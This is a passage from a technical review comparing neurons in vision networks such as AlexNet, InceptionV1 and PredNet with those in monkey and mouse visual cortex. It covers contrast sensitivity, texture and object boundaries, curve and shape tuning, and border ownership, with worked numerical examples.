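Two of the nine tests measured how well people's thresholds for seeing gratings or noise predicted the differences, and two measured masking. The score for these four is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. Another test concerned which contrasts look equal at different spatial frequencies. Its score is an error, so lower is better. Nine encoders were ResNet or ConvNeXt convolutional networks. DINOv2, the family closest to human vision overall, consists of vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The table gives the range for each group and the result with no encoder.

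| Test | No encoder | Nine convolutional encoders | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting brightness gratings | 0.47 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Detecting noise | 0.46 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.43–0.57 |
| Masking by a similar grating | 0.51 | 0.35–0.51 | 0.72–0.95 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.46–0.89 | 0.80–0.98 |
| Matching contrast (error) | 0.27 | 0.45–0.72 | 0.26–0.38 |

All nine encoders did worse than no encoder on both detection tests and on contrast matching. Four did better than no encoder on masking by noise. These results don't support a general claim that convolutional networks acquire human-like contrast sensitivity. They don't directly contradict the 2023 results either, because the two teams read the features in different ways. Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders match people better on masking than on detection because photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few barely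 visible ones on plain backgrounds.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whole models rather than single neurons by asking them whether they could see a pattern. They showed filtered noise at 160 contrast levels to eight models that process both images and text, and defined the threshold as the contrast at which a model answered "yes" 50% of the time. The correlation with the human contrast sensitivity curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched both the curve's shape and its scale. The answers also depended on how the question was worded, which would be unexpected in a measure of early vision.

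Studies in 2026 continued to measure features together. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) extends the feature-distance approach to colour. *JLD* (2026) fitted a measure of visual difference to an encoder with fixed weights, without human judgements, and tested it with gratings on textured backgrounds. The measure became less sensitive to a brightness grating as the local contrast of the background rose, with a median rank correlation of −0.89 across 16 images. Divisive normalisation would produce the same trend, but so could other mechanisms, and the test did not examine individual neurons. The measure was also most sensitive to brightness at a lower spatial frequency than humans are.

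## Which neurons mark boundaries that brightness does not define?

A sharply focused bird can have the same average brightness as the blurred leaves behind it. People still see where the bird ends because its feathers show fine detail and the leaves don't. This is a second-order boundary. Neurons that respond to such boundaries appear from the second layer of AlexNet and about a third of the way into InceptionV1. A first-layer neuron computes only one weighted sum of pixels, which cannot reliably detect a change in texture.

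### Filter, rectify, compare

Suppose that fine stripes meet a flat region in a row of twelve pixels:

10, 50, 10, 50, 10, 50, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30

Both halves have an average brightness of 30. The kernel (−1, 0, 1) gives 0 within the stripes and within the flat region, but 20 and −20 at the two pixels on either side of the boundary. If the stripes begin with a bright pixel instead (50, 10, 50, 10, 50, 10), it gives −20 and 20, because the signs depend only on whether the last stripe is bright or dark.

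All other kernels have the same problem. The two versions of the row add up to 60 at every pixel, twice the value of a uniform row of 30s, so if a kernel's output for one version is higher than for the uniform row, its output for the other is lower by the same amount.

Two filters with a rectifying step between them solve the problem:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Row of pixels | 10, 50, 10, 50, 10, 50, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
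| Filter with (−1, 2, −1) | 80, −80, 80, −80, 60, −20, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Take absolute values | 80, 80, 80, 80, 60, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Compare the two sides with (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0, 20, 80, 120, 80, 20, 0 |

The kernel (−1, 2, −1) responds positively to fine bright stripes and negatively to fine dark ones. Taking absolute values makes both count equally, so the result measures the amount of fine detail around each pixel, which vision scientists call energy. The kernel (1, 1, −1, −1) then adds the energy at two positions and subtracts the energy at the next two. Its output peaks at 120 where its middle falls on the boundary, and both versions of the row give the same result. Without the absolute values, the output at the boundary would be 0, and the two filters would be equivalent to one larger kernel with the limits of any weighted sum.

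This sequence is usually called filter-rectify-filter. In a convolutional network, one layer's kernel, a ReLU and the next layer's kernel can perform the three steps. The ReLU discards the responses to the dark stripes, but the final output at the boundary is still 60 for both versions of the row.

This mechanism responds only when the stripes are on the left. If they are on the right, the last step gives −120, which a ReLU sets to zero. A neuron that detects texture boundaries this way may also respond to ordinary brightness edges. For a plain step from 10 to 50, the sequence in the table gives 0 at the edge but 80 one position to the right.

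### Blurred shapes in AlexNet

An earlier study of macaque monkeys found neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, that responded most to moderately blurred shapes. In a 2019 preprint, *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair gave AlexNet a similar test. They drew 51 simple shapes in up to eight rotations, 362 images in all, and showed the network each image at seven levels of blur. The blur ranged from none to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 32 pixels, in images 227 pixels wide.

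For each neuron, they noted the blur level of the image that produced the strongest response. A neuron met their lax criterion if this level was neither the lowest nor the highest, and if its average response to all the shapes was greater at this level than at the lowest or highest. The strict criterion required that average to exceed every individual response at the lowest and highest levels.

Of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's second layer, 28 met the lax criterion and 7 of those also met the strict one. The share that met the strict criterion rose to 11% in the third layer and 9% in the fourth, which have 384 neurons each. In the output layer, where each neuron represents an ImageNet class, 36 of 1,000 neurons met the strict criterion when the shapes were larger. They included the neurons for Shetland sheepdogs, which have soft fur, and Granny Smith apples, which are round and smoothly shaded.

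Entezari and Bair searched about 36 million patches of photographs for the ten that most activated and the ten that most suppressed each second-layer neuron. Five of the seven strict neurons preferred blurry regions, and one preferred gradual shading. The seventh preferred a blurry or blank region at the lower left with fine texture at the upper right, and the opposite arrangement suppressed it. They named neurons of this kind blur-contrast boundary units. The seventh neuron's preferred patches also tended to darken from the lower left to the upper right, so this example does not cleanly separate blur from brightness.

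The two criteria are poorly suited to finding such neurons. Blurring a whole shape raises the response on the side where the neuron prefers blur and lowers it on the side where it prefers detail, so the effects can cancel. Entezari and Bair therefore inspected the preferred patches of all 256 second-layer neurons by eye. They judged 36 (14%) to be mainly blur-contrast boundary units and another 16 (6%) to be so to a lesser degree.

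These counts depend on subjective judgements about photographs, in which blur, colour and brightness often change together. One boundary neuron that was not detected using the blurred shapes preferred small red targets beside a featureless whitish area, so colour may matter to it as much as blur. Blank regions are also hard to tell from blurry ones. Entezari and Bair concluded that the field needed artificial images with boundaries defined only by blur.

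### High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1

The 2021 article *High-Low Frequency Detectors* includes a test of roughly that kind on InceptionV1. It examines 15 of the 256 neurons in layer mixed3a, about 6%. Each responds to high spatial frequency (fine detail) on one side of its receptive field and low spatial frequency (coarse detail) on the other.

The researchers' feature visualisations all had fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. To look for other preferences, they also optimised several images at once for one neuron, rewarding differences between the images. The contrast between fine and coarse detail remained in every image. They took this as fairly good evidence that the neurons are not sensitive to other patterns. That is optimistic, because this method could easily miss a weaker response to ordinary edges.

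The ImageNet photo patches that most activated one of the neurons were more varied. Many showed a detailed object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The researchers concluded that these neurons are not boundary detectors, because they also respond to changes in frequency within one object or surface.

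The researchers made artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the orientation of the pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 neurons covered all 360°. A detector that ignored which side was finer would need only 180°. These images are stronger evidence than the photographs because objects and their colours play no part. But the images contained no plain steps in brightness, so they don't show how strongly the same neurons respond to ordinary edges.

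### How the weights produce the response

The weights show that these neurons use a form of filter-rectify-filter. Most of their strong weights connect to two groups of neurons in the preceding layer, conv2d2, one that responds to fine textures and one to coarse textures. In a detector that prefers fine detail on the left, the fine-texture group has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the coarse-texture group has the reverse. All the detectors use the same two groups but differ in the spatial arrangement of the weights.

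The researchers checked this grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of weights with a few patterns. Each pattern consisted of a list of non-negative amounts, one for each incoming neuron, and a small spatial grid whose entries could be negative. The researchers found two patterns and tested their combined responses on artificial textures. One pattern responded to fine textures and the other to coarse textures, and orientation made little difference to either.

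If H is the response to fine texture and L the response to coarse texture, a detector that prefers fine detail on the left computes something close to

max(0, b + H_left − L_left − H_right + L_right)

If each response is 1 when its texture is present and 0 otherwise, and the bias is zero, then fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right give 2. Replacing the coarse texture with a blank region gives 1. Fine texture on both sides gives 0, and so does coarse texture on the left with fine texture on the right. A bias of −1 would remove the response to the blank region, so whether a neuron distinguishes a blurred region from a blank one depends partly on its bias.

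InceptionV1 has a narrow step between conv2d2 and mixed3a that forces many signals through a few channels. This may have made the two patterns look tidier than they otherwise would. But *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar pairs of patterns in networks without this step, so the narrow step cannot be the whole explanation. The fine-texture pattern also responds slightly to bright green and magenta.

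The researchers found individual neurons of the same type in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In each network, these neurons together covered all orientations. An AlexNet trained on photographs of places also had some candidates. In the ordinary AlexNet, the detectors are in the second convolutional layer, where Entezari and Bair found their blur-contrast boundary units. The two sets probably overlap, though neither work compares them. Two teams using different methods found very similar neurons, which is good evidence that the feature is real, even if the exact counts are uncertain.

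### From texture changes to object boundaries

A change in texture is only one sign of an object's boundary. A white cup on a white cloth may differ from the cloth mainly in shading, while a red cup on green grass also differs in colour and texture. Some neurons in InceptionV1 combine several of these signs.

They form part of an inventory that Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI published in 2020. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article, describes how the team sorted the neurons of InceptionV1's first five layers into families. The first layer is simple, with 85% of its neurons in just two families, detectors of lines and detectors of contrasting colours. The fifth layer has more than a dozen families. The neurons most relevant to boundaries develop as follows:

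| Layer | Neurons in layer | Relevant families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Lines and colour contrast (85% together) |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Colour contrast, and edges regardless of which side is darker |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Colour contrast, lines (about 25%), and a handful of neurons that prefer different textures on the two sides |
| mixed3a | 256 | Colour contrast and high-low frequency detectors (15 neurons, or 6%) |
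| mixed3b | 480 | Colour contrast and object boundaries |

In the first three layers, colour-contrast neurons generally detect contrast between near-opposite colours, such as blue and yellow. From mixed3a onwards, many detect contrast between a colour and the absence of colour. Olah's team grouped neurons into families by looking for resemblances and, as Dynamically Typed notes, accepted that the scheme might be "ultimately somewhat arbitrary". Another team might group the neurons differently, so each family's share is only a guide to what is common in InceptionV1.

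The boundary neurons in mixed3b receive strong input from the high-low frequency detectors. The researchers ranked mixed3b's neurons by the overall size of their weights from these detectors, and eight of the top 20 helped detect boundaries. Others in the layer responded to bumps, curves or textures.

Neuron 345, one of the boundary neurons, responds to vertical boundaries. It has positive weights from detectors for fine detail on the left and detectors for fine detail on the right, so it responds whichever side the detail is on. In the striped example, one detector gives 120 when the stripes are on the left, and its mirror image gives 120 when they are on the right. Applying a ReLU to each output and adding the results gives 120 in both cases. Neuron 345 also receives input from edge detectors, colour-contrast neurons and neurons that respond where lines end.

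A neuron that combines changes in brightness, colour and texture could help to separate objects from shadows. Suppose that each change contributes 10 and the neuron has a bias of −15. A shadow on a plain wall changes only the brightness, so the sum is 10 − 15 = −5 and the neuron outputs 0. A cup that differs from the tablecloth in all three gives 30 − 15 = 15. With no bias, the shadow would give 10, so whether a real boundary neuron ignores shadows depends on its bias and the size of its weights.

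Negative weights from the high-low frequency detectors reduce a neuron's response when texture changes at a place where the object should continue. For example, they can make a neuron that responds to two parallel boundaries respond less when the strip between them does not continue in the right direction.

This account is convincing about which signals reach the boundary neurons, since it comes directly from the weights. It is less convincing about the name "object boundary detector", because the evidence for that name is only weights and example images. It includes no measurement of how often the neurons respond to the outlines of objects compared with shadows, stripes or folds in cloth. Annotated photographs would allow that comparison.

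### Two-part neurons in mouse cortex

In 2019, Entezari and Bair predicted that the visual cortex might also contain blur-contrast boundary neurons. A study of mice has since found neurons that partly fit the description. Textbooks describe two main cell types in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. Simple cells respond to an edge at a particular position, and complex cells respond to an edge of a particular orientation over a range of positions. Both specialise in differences in brightness, as *How mice see* (Bernstein Network, 2026) explains.

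In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences outside this scheme. They recorded V1 neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs from ImageNet, then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. Across 33,714 neurons, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after correcting for noise in the recordings.

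For each neuron, they used this "digital twin" to construct 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of its maximum. They then showed the images to the mice and measured the same neurons' responses. On average, the images produced 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, somewhat below the prediction but much more than most photographs would.

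For many neurons, the 20 images shared a fixed pattern in one part and had different pieces of a single texture in the other. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from a fixed pattern and a texture. These produced 86% of the response to the original 20. Images with texture across the whole receptive field produced only 31%, so the neurons needed both parts.

The two parts also differed in spatial frequency. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77% preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. To see whether this could help to find boundaries, the team took photographs of birds and replaced each bird and its background with gratings, leaving the outline in place. The gratings could differ in frequency, in orientation or in both. For comparison, some images contained one grating throughout. The table gives the type of image that produced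 the strongest predicted response:

| Type of image | Share of 1,200 mouse neurons |
|---|---|
| Boundary between different frequencies | 39.2% |
| Boundary between different orientations | 21.6% |
| Boundary between gratings that differ in both | 38.3% |
| One grating throughout | 0.9% |

Most simulated simple cells (83.3%) and complex cells (75%) preferred one grating throughout. Without this comparison, the mouse result might reflect only a larger supply of images with boundaries.

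All the figures in the table are predictions by the digital twin. Alexander Ecker, a member of the team, says in the Bernstein Network announcement that experiments in mice confirmed the properties the model predicted. Those experiments confirmed the predictions for the constructed images and the two-part structure, but the team tested the bird-shaped gratings only in the model. Spatial frequency also had a modest effect on the predicted responses to pieces of natural images. Finer detail raised the response for the texture part (median correlation 0.09) and lowered it for the fixed part (−0.14).

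### How close is the match?

Ding and colleagues write in their discussion that the two-part structure "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, and they suggest that biological and artificial vision may share this way of detecting boundaries. An earlier version, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, made the comparison more strongly, calling the resemblance "striking" and including it in the abstract. The published abstract omits it.

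The more cautious wording seems right. Both kinds of neuron compare fine detail on one side with coarse detail on the other, and both teams found them partly by constructing varied images that strongly activated them. But the coarse side of an InceptionV1 detector responds to coarse textures in general, whereas the fixed part of a mouse neuron requires a particular pattern. When Ding and colleagues replaced that pattern with random pieces of photographs, the response fell to 55%. Many of the mouse neurons also preferred boundaries between different orientations, which the InceptionV1 tests did not examine.

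About three quarters of the sampled mouse neurons had the frequency preference, compared with 6% of the neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer. The methods may explain part of that gap, since the InceptionV1 researchers picked out a family by its appearance, while the mouse team measured a preference that could be small. Showing the bird-shaped gratings to all 256 neurons in mixed3a, including the 15 detectors, would make the two proportions directly comparable.

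## Do neurons register an outline's shape and which side is the object?

A neuron that only detects boundaries doesn't register whether a cup's outline is straight or curved, or which side of the outline the cup is on. InceptionV1 and AlexNet both have neurons that respond to a particular curve or corner. The best evidence for neurons that register which side the object is on comes from PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. It is much less clear that ordinary image classifiers have them.

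### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. In 2020, Olah and his collaborators examined ten of them in mixed3b, the layer that also contains the object-boundary neurons. Each of the ten responds most to curves facing one direction. When the researchers rotated photographs, each neuron's activation rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped responding, another started. There were some gaps between the ten, and neurons that respond to two different curves help fill them. Researchers using sparse autoencoders later found more curve features in the network.

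The team also drew artificial curves of every orientation and many radii. The best drawings activated a neuron by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii. Tight curves activated them over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones did, as expected, since a full circle contains curves facing in every direction and a straight line contains none.

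Straight edges at the preferred orientation still produced a partial response. To test whether orientation alone was enough, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines and rounded off the corner in steps. The response grew with each step towards a smooth arc, so these neurons prefer curves. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference. The neurons' feature visualisations have opposite colours on the two sides of the curve, so a colour difference across the curve may strengthen the response even if the choice of colours hardly matters. However, some barely visible changes in orientation or curvature altered the activation by several standard deviations.

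For one neuron, number 379, a member of the team sorted more than 800 natural image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing more than 45° away from the preferred direction, and patches with no curve. The patches with the strongest activations nearly all showed the preferred curve. Those near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arc, and the most negative values before the ReLU came from curves facing the wrong way.

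However, the neuron's output is above zero only about 11% of the time, and then it is usually weak. When the researchers weighted each case by the size of its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They think much of the rest came from subtle curves that the labeller had missed, because they could see such curves after tracing the activation back through the network. That may be right, but the tracing uses the neuron's own weights, so it would tend to show curves in any patch that activated the neuron.

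The weights provide a separate check. The mixed3b neurons take their input from mixed3a, which also has curve detectors. Those curve detectors depend on neurons in conv2d2, some of which respond to small curves and others to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it.

Line neurons can be combined into a curve detector. Suppose that a line neuron outputs 1 for a line at its preferred angle, 0.5 for a line 30° away and 0 for a line 60° away. An arch detector adds the outputs of three line neurons and a bias of −1.5. The three neurons respond most to a line rising at 30° on the left, a level line in the middle and a line falling at 30° on the right.

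| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Sum with bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Level straight line | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bowl | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Neuron 379's responses to the three kinds of shape follow the same order. The real detectors are more complicated. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, for example, they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but this second response disappears by mixed3b. The team used the account to rebuild the curve detectors in a small network by hand.

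A curve in a photograph is not always an object's outline. Many of the patches that most activated neuron 379 showed clocks, which have curved markings as well as curved rims. One layer later, in mixed4a, a neuron that looked like a curve detector with puzzling extra preferences turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The researchers acknowledge that at this depth, whether a neuron detects a shape or an object becomes a judgement call.

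### Outline shape in AlexNet

Some neurons in V4, an area of monkey visual cortex, respond to one feature at one place on an outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for the same preference in AlexNet. They used 362 images, each a white shape on a black background, that physiologists had shown to monkeys. Entezari and Bair later used the same images in their study of blur.

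The team described each unit's preference with a model from the monkey research. It treats an outline as a series of points, each with a curvature c and an angular position a around the shape's centre. Curvature runs from −1 for a sharp dent to 1 for a sharp point. The predicted response is

k · max over all points of [ exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_a set how narrowly the unit is tuned to each, and k is a scaling factor. Because the formula takes a maximum, the unit's response depends only on the best-matching point on the outline.

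For neuron 113 in AlexNet's second layer, the best fit was a sharp point at the upper left, with μ_c = 1, σ_c = 0.39, μ_a = 135° and σ_a = 23°. If k is 1, the predicted response to a shape with exactly that feature is 1. The prediction falls to 0.15 if the point is at the far left instead, 45° away, and nothing else on the outline matches better. For a straight stretch at the upper left, it is 0.04. The predictions correlated with the neuron's responses to the 362 shapes at almost 0.8.

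From the second layer on, the typical fit was slightly better than in V4, where the median correlation for 109 neurons was 0.48. But recordings from monkeys are noisy, and after a correction for noise, the fit was better in V4 than in any layer. The fit also depended on training. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units reached a correlation of 0.5, and none fit as well as the best units of the trained network.

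A V4 neuron that prefers a shape at one position usually prefers it at nearby positions too. To test this in AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes sideways within each receptive field and computed

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) · SD(pⱼ)

TI stands for translation invariance, pᵢ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i, and the sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose three shapes produce responses of 6, 4 and 2 at one position. If they produce 3, 2 and 1 at another, TI is 1, because the preference is unchanged even though every response has halved. If they instead produce 1, 2 and 3 there, TI is −1.

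Neuron 113 scored low on this test. When the shapes were 13 pixels to the left of centre, it still responded at 87% of its full strength, but to different shapes. Most neurons in the second layer behaved similarly. The median TI approached or exceeded that of 39 V4 neurons only in the fifth convolutional layer and the three fully connected layers after it, where every unit takes input from the whole image.

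The best unit in the network had a fit of 0.77 and a TI of 0.91. The highest scores in V4 were 0.80 and 0.97, though they came from different neurons in different experiments. Pospisil and colleagues ranked units by how close they came to a perfect score on both measures, without setting a cut-off for "V4-like", so the study gives no percentage of such units for each layer. They found that good candidates become common only in the middle and deeper layers, mainly because TI rises so much with depth. The analysis left out units that responded to very few of the shapes, and 13% of units across the network responded to none.

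Plain white shapes can't show whether a unit uses outlines in photographs, so the team looked at the patches from 50,000 photographs that most activated the ten highest-ranked units in each layer.

| Layer | What the highest-ranked units preferred in photographs | Best photograph's response relative to best shape's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lines and textures, whether or not they bounded an object | About 2 times |
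| 3 to 5 | Often part of an object's outline, or a whole circle | About 2 times in layers 3 and 4 |
| 6 and 7 | Objects with rounded tops, or with points like a wolf's ears | About 4 to 5 times |
| 8 (class labels) | Classes such as golf balls and red wolves | More than 8 times |

One second-layer neuron responded as strongly to the pattern on a bedspread as to the edge of an object. In the fifth layer, another responded to upward-pointing shapes, including wolves' ears and steeples. Neurons in the last three layers had consistent preferences among the plain shapes, but outline was evidently only part of what activated them. The middle layers therefore contain the best candidates for neurons that register the shape of an outline. This conclusion depends on how the researchers interpreted the images that most strongly activated ten neurons per layer, and they didn't count how often those neurons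 responded to something else.

A neuron in the third layer responded most to the lower edge of pale objects, especially dogs' paws. It may respond because the object is above the edge, or only because the paler region is above it. The responses to the white shapes cannot show which, because the object was always the paler side.

### Testing for border ownership

Physiologists who study border ownership in monkeys solve that problem with four images, each with one side of a square at the centre of the neuron's receptive field. In one image a light square lies to the left of that point, and in another a dark square lies to the right. Both produce the same edge there, light on the left and dark on the right, even though the object is on opposite sides. The other two images swap light and dark.

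With L for the responses to squares on the left and R for squares on the right, an ownership index is

(L₁ + L₂ − R₁ − R₂) / (L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂)

Subscript 1 refers to an edge with its light side on the left, and subscript 2 refers to an edge with its dark side on the left. The table gives made-up responses for two neurons.

| Image | Edge at the centre | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light square on the left (L₁) | Light, dark | 8 | 8 |
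| Dark square on the right (R₁) | Light, dark | 4 | 8 |
| Dark square on the left (L₂) | Dark, light | 6 | 2 |
| Light square on the right (R₂) | Dark, light | 3 | 2 |

Neuron A has an index of (14 − 7)/21 = 0.33. It responds more to squares on the left whichever way the contrast runs. Neuron B has an index of 0 because its only preference is for edges that are light on the left. But if the test used only light squares, neuron B's response would be 8 for squares on the left and 2 for squares on the right, an apparent index of 0.6. The test must therefore balance contrast polarity, the direction of the change from light to dark.

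Balancing does not remove every ambiguity. A neuron that gave 8, 4, 3 and 3 for the four images in the table would have an index of 4/18 = 0.22, even though it prefers the left for only one polarity, so it is safer to look at the two polarities separately as well.

The other sides of the square must also stay outside the neuron's classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus alone can activate the neuron. Ownership neurons in monkeys pass this test because features outside that region, such as the square's corners, change their response to the edge. In *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes*, Williford and von der Heydt (2016) found that some neurons in V2, the area after V1, also consistently signal the object's side in photographs, and that their preferences agree with those for simple squares.

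A strict version of this condition rules out border ownership in a feedforward network, where signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones. If a neuron's receptive field, the whole area that can affect it, contains only the edge, the first two images in the table give it the same input, so its two activations must be equal. A feedforward neuron can register which side the object is on only if its receptive field includes more of the object. In a network with feedback, neurons that cover a larger area can also send signals back to those that cover a smaller one.

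### Built in, taught or learned unprompted

Researchers have designed several models to include ownership neurons. *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes* (Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur, 2019) combines edge detectors with "grouping" cells, which respond to rough object shapes and send feedback. *Early recurrence enables figure border ownership* (Mehrani and Tsotsos, 2019) gives each oriented edge detector two ownership neurons that prefer opposite sides. Neurons with large receptive fields, modelled on brain area MT, adjust the responses of both. These models show that a proposed mechanism works, but they aren't evidence that training would produce one.

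In the model from Eguchi and Stringer's *Neural network model develops border ownership representation through visually guided learning*, connections from higher layers to lower ones helped ownership neurons develop as the network learned from images. Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025) point out in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* that this mechanism failed when a scene contained more than one object. They also describe two networks that developed ownership signals after other researchers trained them to separate objects from their backgrounds. Such training directly rewards a network for finding the object's side. Even so, the signals in one of the two, a feedforward network, changed with the object's size and seemed to depend on differences within the classical receptive field.

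Ye and colleagues tested whether border ownership would appear without any such instruction in PredNet, a convolutional network with feedback and a form of memory. At each step, PredNet predicts the next frame of a video, compares the prediction with the real frame, and passes the error up through four layers. Each layer has error units, which carry the difference between prediction and input, and representation units, which help make the next prediction. The network had learned from 4,114 short clips filmed by cameras on cars in Germany, and nobody had marked the objects in them.

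The test used squares 50 pixels wide in two shades of grey, at ten orientations, with the square on either side of the edge and both contrast polarities. The researchers found each unit's classical receptive field by lighting or darkening one pixel at a time. They kept only units whose field included the centre of the edge and extended no more than 20 pixels from it, so the field didn't reach the square's other sides. They shuffled the labels for the object's side 5,000 times to see how large an average index could arise by chance.

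About 5% of the units would pass by chance. Among the error units, 20 to 40% passed in the upper three layers and 8.7% in the lowest. The share of representation units that passed was also above chance in two of the middle layers, but not in the lowest. Most of the units that passed kept their preferred side when the square moved or changed size.

The size of the index is harder to interpret. Some PredNet activations are negative, so the researchers added 1 to all of them before computing it. For one example unit at one moment, this lowered the index from 0.68 to 0.015. The shift doesn't affect which side a unit prefers, but the resulting values can't be compared with those from monkeys. For that comparison, Ye and colleagues used the ratio of a unit's responses to the two sides over the whole presentation. The example unit's response to the non-preferred side was 56% of its response to the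 preferred side, which is within the range for monkey neurons.

The study treats each position in a feature map as a separate unit, so several of the 133 ownership units in one layer may be copies of a single neuron at neighbouring positions. Single pixels are also very weak stimuli, and Fu's experiments in AlexNet showed that weak stimuli can map a receptive field badly. Some of the "outside" influence may therefore come from the weakly responsive outer part of an ordinary receptive field.

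Two further results suggest there is more to it than that. When the researchers showed parts of the square separately, along with the central edge, many parts contributed to the side preference, and those on the non-preferred side reduced the response more. Ownership units also continued to signal the object's side for several steps after the square was replaced by an edge with no object on either side. This signal lasted longer than the units' responses to other patterns that disappeared, and it reversed quickly if a square appeared on the opposite side. Neurons in monkeys do the same. But in monkeys, parts of the square on the preferred side tend to raise the response slightly, whereas in PredNet the parts on both sides often push it in the same direction.

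To test whether prediction was responsible, the team trained a new copy of PredNet on sequences of identical frames. This copy did not develop a significant share of ownership units, but one trained on video at half the frame rate did. This is good evidence that a changing scene matters, although repeating a still image is also a much easier task, which may lead to simpler neurons of every kind.

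### What happens when ownership units are switched off

Ye and colleagues next set chosen units to zero and measured the change in prediction error:

relative change = (error after − error before) / error before

The researchers compared ownership units with units that had met the same receptive-field conditions but failed the ownership test. Removing units that respond more strongly to the videos could do more damage, so they also compared groups with matching response strengths. In most of the groups tested, removing ownership units raised the error on videos of a single moving square more than removing the same number of other units did. The result was similar for videos with up to five squares moving in different directions.

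PredNet therefore uses these units, at least for moving squares. The advantage may partly reflect how the researchers chose the units. They classed a unit as an ownership unit if it distinguished between grey squares, and the single-square videos showed squares of the same size and shades. The videos with several squares of various sizes partly reduce this concern, but they also show only squares.

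On 41 natural driving videos, the difference was clear only for the error units in one of the upper layers. The effects were smaller, and there was too little data to repeat the comparison with matched response strengths. The researchers suggest that ownership signals help because the parts of an object move together, so a network that represents which side of a border the object is on can shift the whole surface at once. They did not test this explanation and say the mechanism remains unknown.

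### Can a feedforward classifier do it?

Unlike PredNet, most of the networks in which researchers have found edge, curve and boundary neurons have no feedback. Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026) tested the feedforward case in *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation* by training several convolutional networks on simple overlapping shapes. The networks could infer border ownership, and they relied heavily on junctions, where outlines meet. When one sheet of paper partly covers another, the back sheet's outline stops at the front sheet's edge. The two lines form a T, and the bar across its top belongs to the front sheet.

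Performance rose almost in proportion to how much of the surrounding picture was visible. Yip and colleagues take this to support the view that feedback and sideways connections in the brain reduce the amount of visual information needed. The result shows that a feedforward network can compute border ownership when its training images require it, but not whether a network trained only to label photographs would learn to do so.

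InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors may roughly indicate which side of a boundary is the object. Each responds when fine detail is on one particular side, which is often the object's side in photographs with blurred backgrounds. But these detectors rely on texture next to the boundary, so the standard test would probably miss them because its plain squares have no texture. They would also indicate the wrong side if the background were sharp and the object blurred. Neuron 345, the object-boundary neuron in mixed3b, combines input from detectors for each side, so its response doesn't show which side has the detail.

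### Boundaries that people perceive

A neuron in a classifier might respond more to the boundaries of objects than to other edges without registering which side the object is on. *V1 neurons are tuned to perceptual borders in natural scenes* (Papale, Zuiderbaan and colleagues, 2024) tested for this preference in the brain, using photographs in which people had marked the boundaries they considered important.

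Object boundaries tend to have high contrast, so a neuron that responds only to contrast can seem to prefer boundaries. Suppose that a neuron outputs 2 at low contrast and 8 at high contrast, whether or not the contrast comes from a boundary. If two thirds of the marked boundaries have high contrast and only one third of the other places do, the neuron averages 6 at boundaries and 4 elsewhere. The difference disappears when places of equal contrast are compared, because the neuron outputs 2 at low contrast and 8 at high contrast in both groups.

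Papale and colleagues made this comparison in brain scans of four people, recordings at 77 sites in V1 of two awake monkeys, and earlier recordings of 431 single neurons in two anaesthetised monkeys. In all three datasets, responses were stronger at marked boundaries than at other places with the same contrast. The difference was significant at 64% of the sites in one awake monkey and 81% in the other.

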